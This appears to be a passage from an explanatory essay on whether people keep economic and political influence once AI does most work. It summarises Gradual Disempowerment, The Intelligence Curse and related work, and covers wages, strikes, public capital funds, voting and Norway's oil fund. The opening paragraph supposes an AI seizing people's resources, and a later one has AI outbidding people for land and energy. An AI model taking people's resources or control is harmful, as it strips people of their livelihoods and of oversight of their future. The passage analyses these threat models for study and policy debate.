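Whether gains from trade protect people also depends on who would profit from seizing their property. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which could seize the property of the people it arrested and therefore targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. This made foreign merchants reluctant to do business in Portugal. The country as a whole would have gained from leaving the merchants alone, but the Inquisition kept the property while others bore most of the losses. Similarly, an AI or a company that seized people's resources might not be the one that lost the benefits of trading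 with them.

### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose control of their future without anyone attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence them just by being necessary, since a company without workers or a state without taxpayers would collapse. This second influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

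In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of the economy and wages about 60% of national income. Most households depend on their earnings to spend, so if AI takes over their work, companies have less reason to produce what those households want. A state that gets its revenue from AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

Workers would also lose bargaining power. In the post-AGI economy that Restrepo describes, output would barely drop if half of them stopped working, so a government or an employer could wait out even an enormous strike.

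No individual company has to want this outcome. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies into letting AI make more decisions, because companies that insist on human approval will be slower. People will also invest less in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the handover more likely. Companies that profit from AI can then spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to resist.

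In the milder version of this future, people get richer but have less and less say in how the economy develops. In the more extreme version, AI outbids people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, much as in the models where wages fall below subsistence. AI takes people's resources in this case too, but legally.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some governments with large oil revenues to neglect their citizens, whose taxes they don't need. Drago worries that AI could have the same effect on a much larger scale. Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) summarises the concern that AI could become the main factor of production, which would reduce the incentive to invest in people.

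*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. But a recession, a chip shortage or a frightening accident could slow AI down and give people time to react. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would react in time, because they would have to act through the economy, the state and culture, which are all changing at once.

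### Capital and votes

People who aren't needed as workers can still have influence as owners. Suppose national income grows from 100 to 1,000 while total wages fall from 60 to 10. If a public fund owns a fifth of all capital and shares out the income equally, it pays people a total of 198, more than three times their earlier wages. They can spend this money on what they want, so companies again have a reason to produce it.

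Kulveit and colleagues accept that owning capital or receiving government payments could keep people well off, but they are less sure that it would keep people in charge. If AI makes investment decisions too quickly for anyone to follow, owners may have little control over how their capital is used. Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it. If AI takes over that work too, people's property is secure only as long as the AI protects it.

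Unlike trade, voting offers people protection that doesn't depend on how useful they are. Retired people do little paid work, yet in most rich democracies they receive pensions and health care, partly because they vote in large numbers. However, today's workers also support pensions because they expect to retire themselves, a reason that doesn't apply to an AI.

Norway suggests that a country can avoid the resource curse if it has strong institutions before the money arrives. It was an established democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it now saves much of the revenue in a public fund. But most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, so their government has continued to depend on their work. We don't know whether democracy would survive if hardly anyone's work were needed, because no country has yet been in that situation.

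Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies can't vote, but governments still mostly respect their contracts because driving them away would be expensive. People in an economy run by AI could be in the opposite position, able to vote but no longer expensive to mistreat. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes, among other remedies, making institutions more democratic as AI becomes more powerful. Such reforms, or a public fund like Norway's, would be easier to win while companies and governments still need people's work and can be hurt by strikes.
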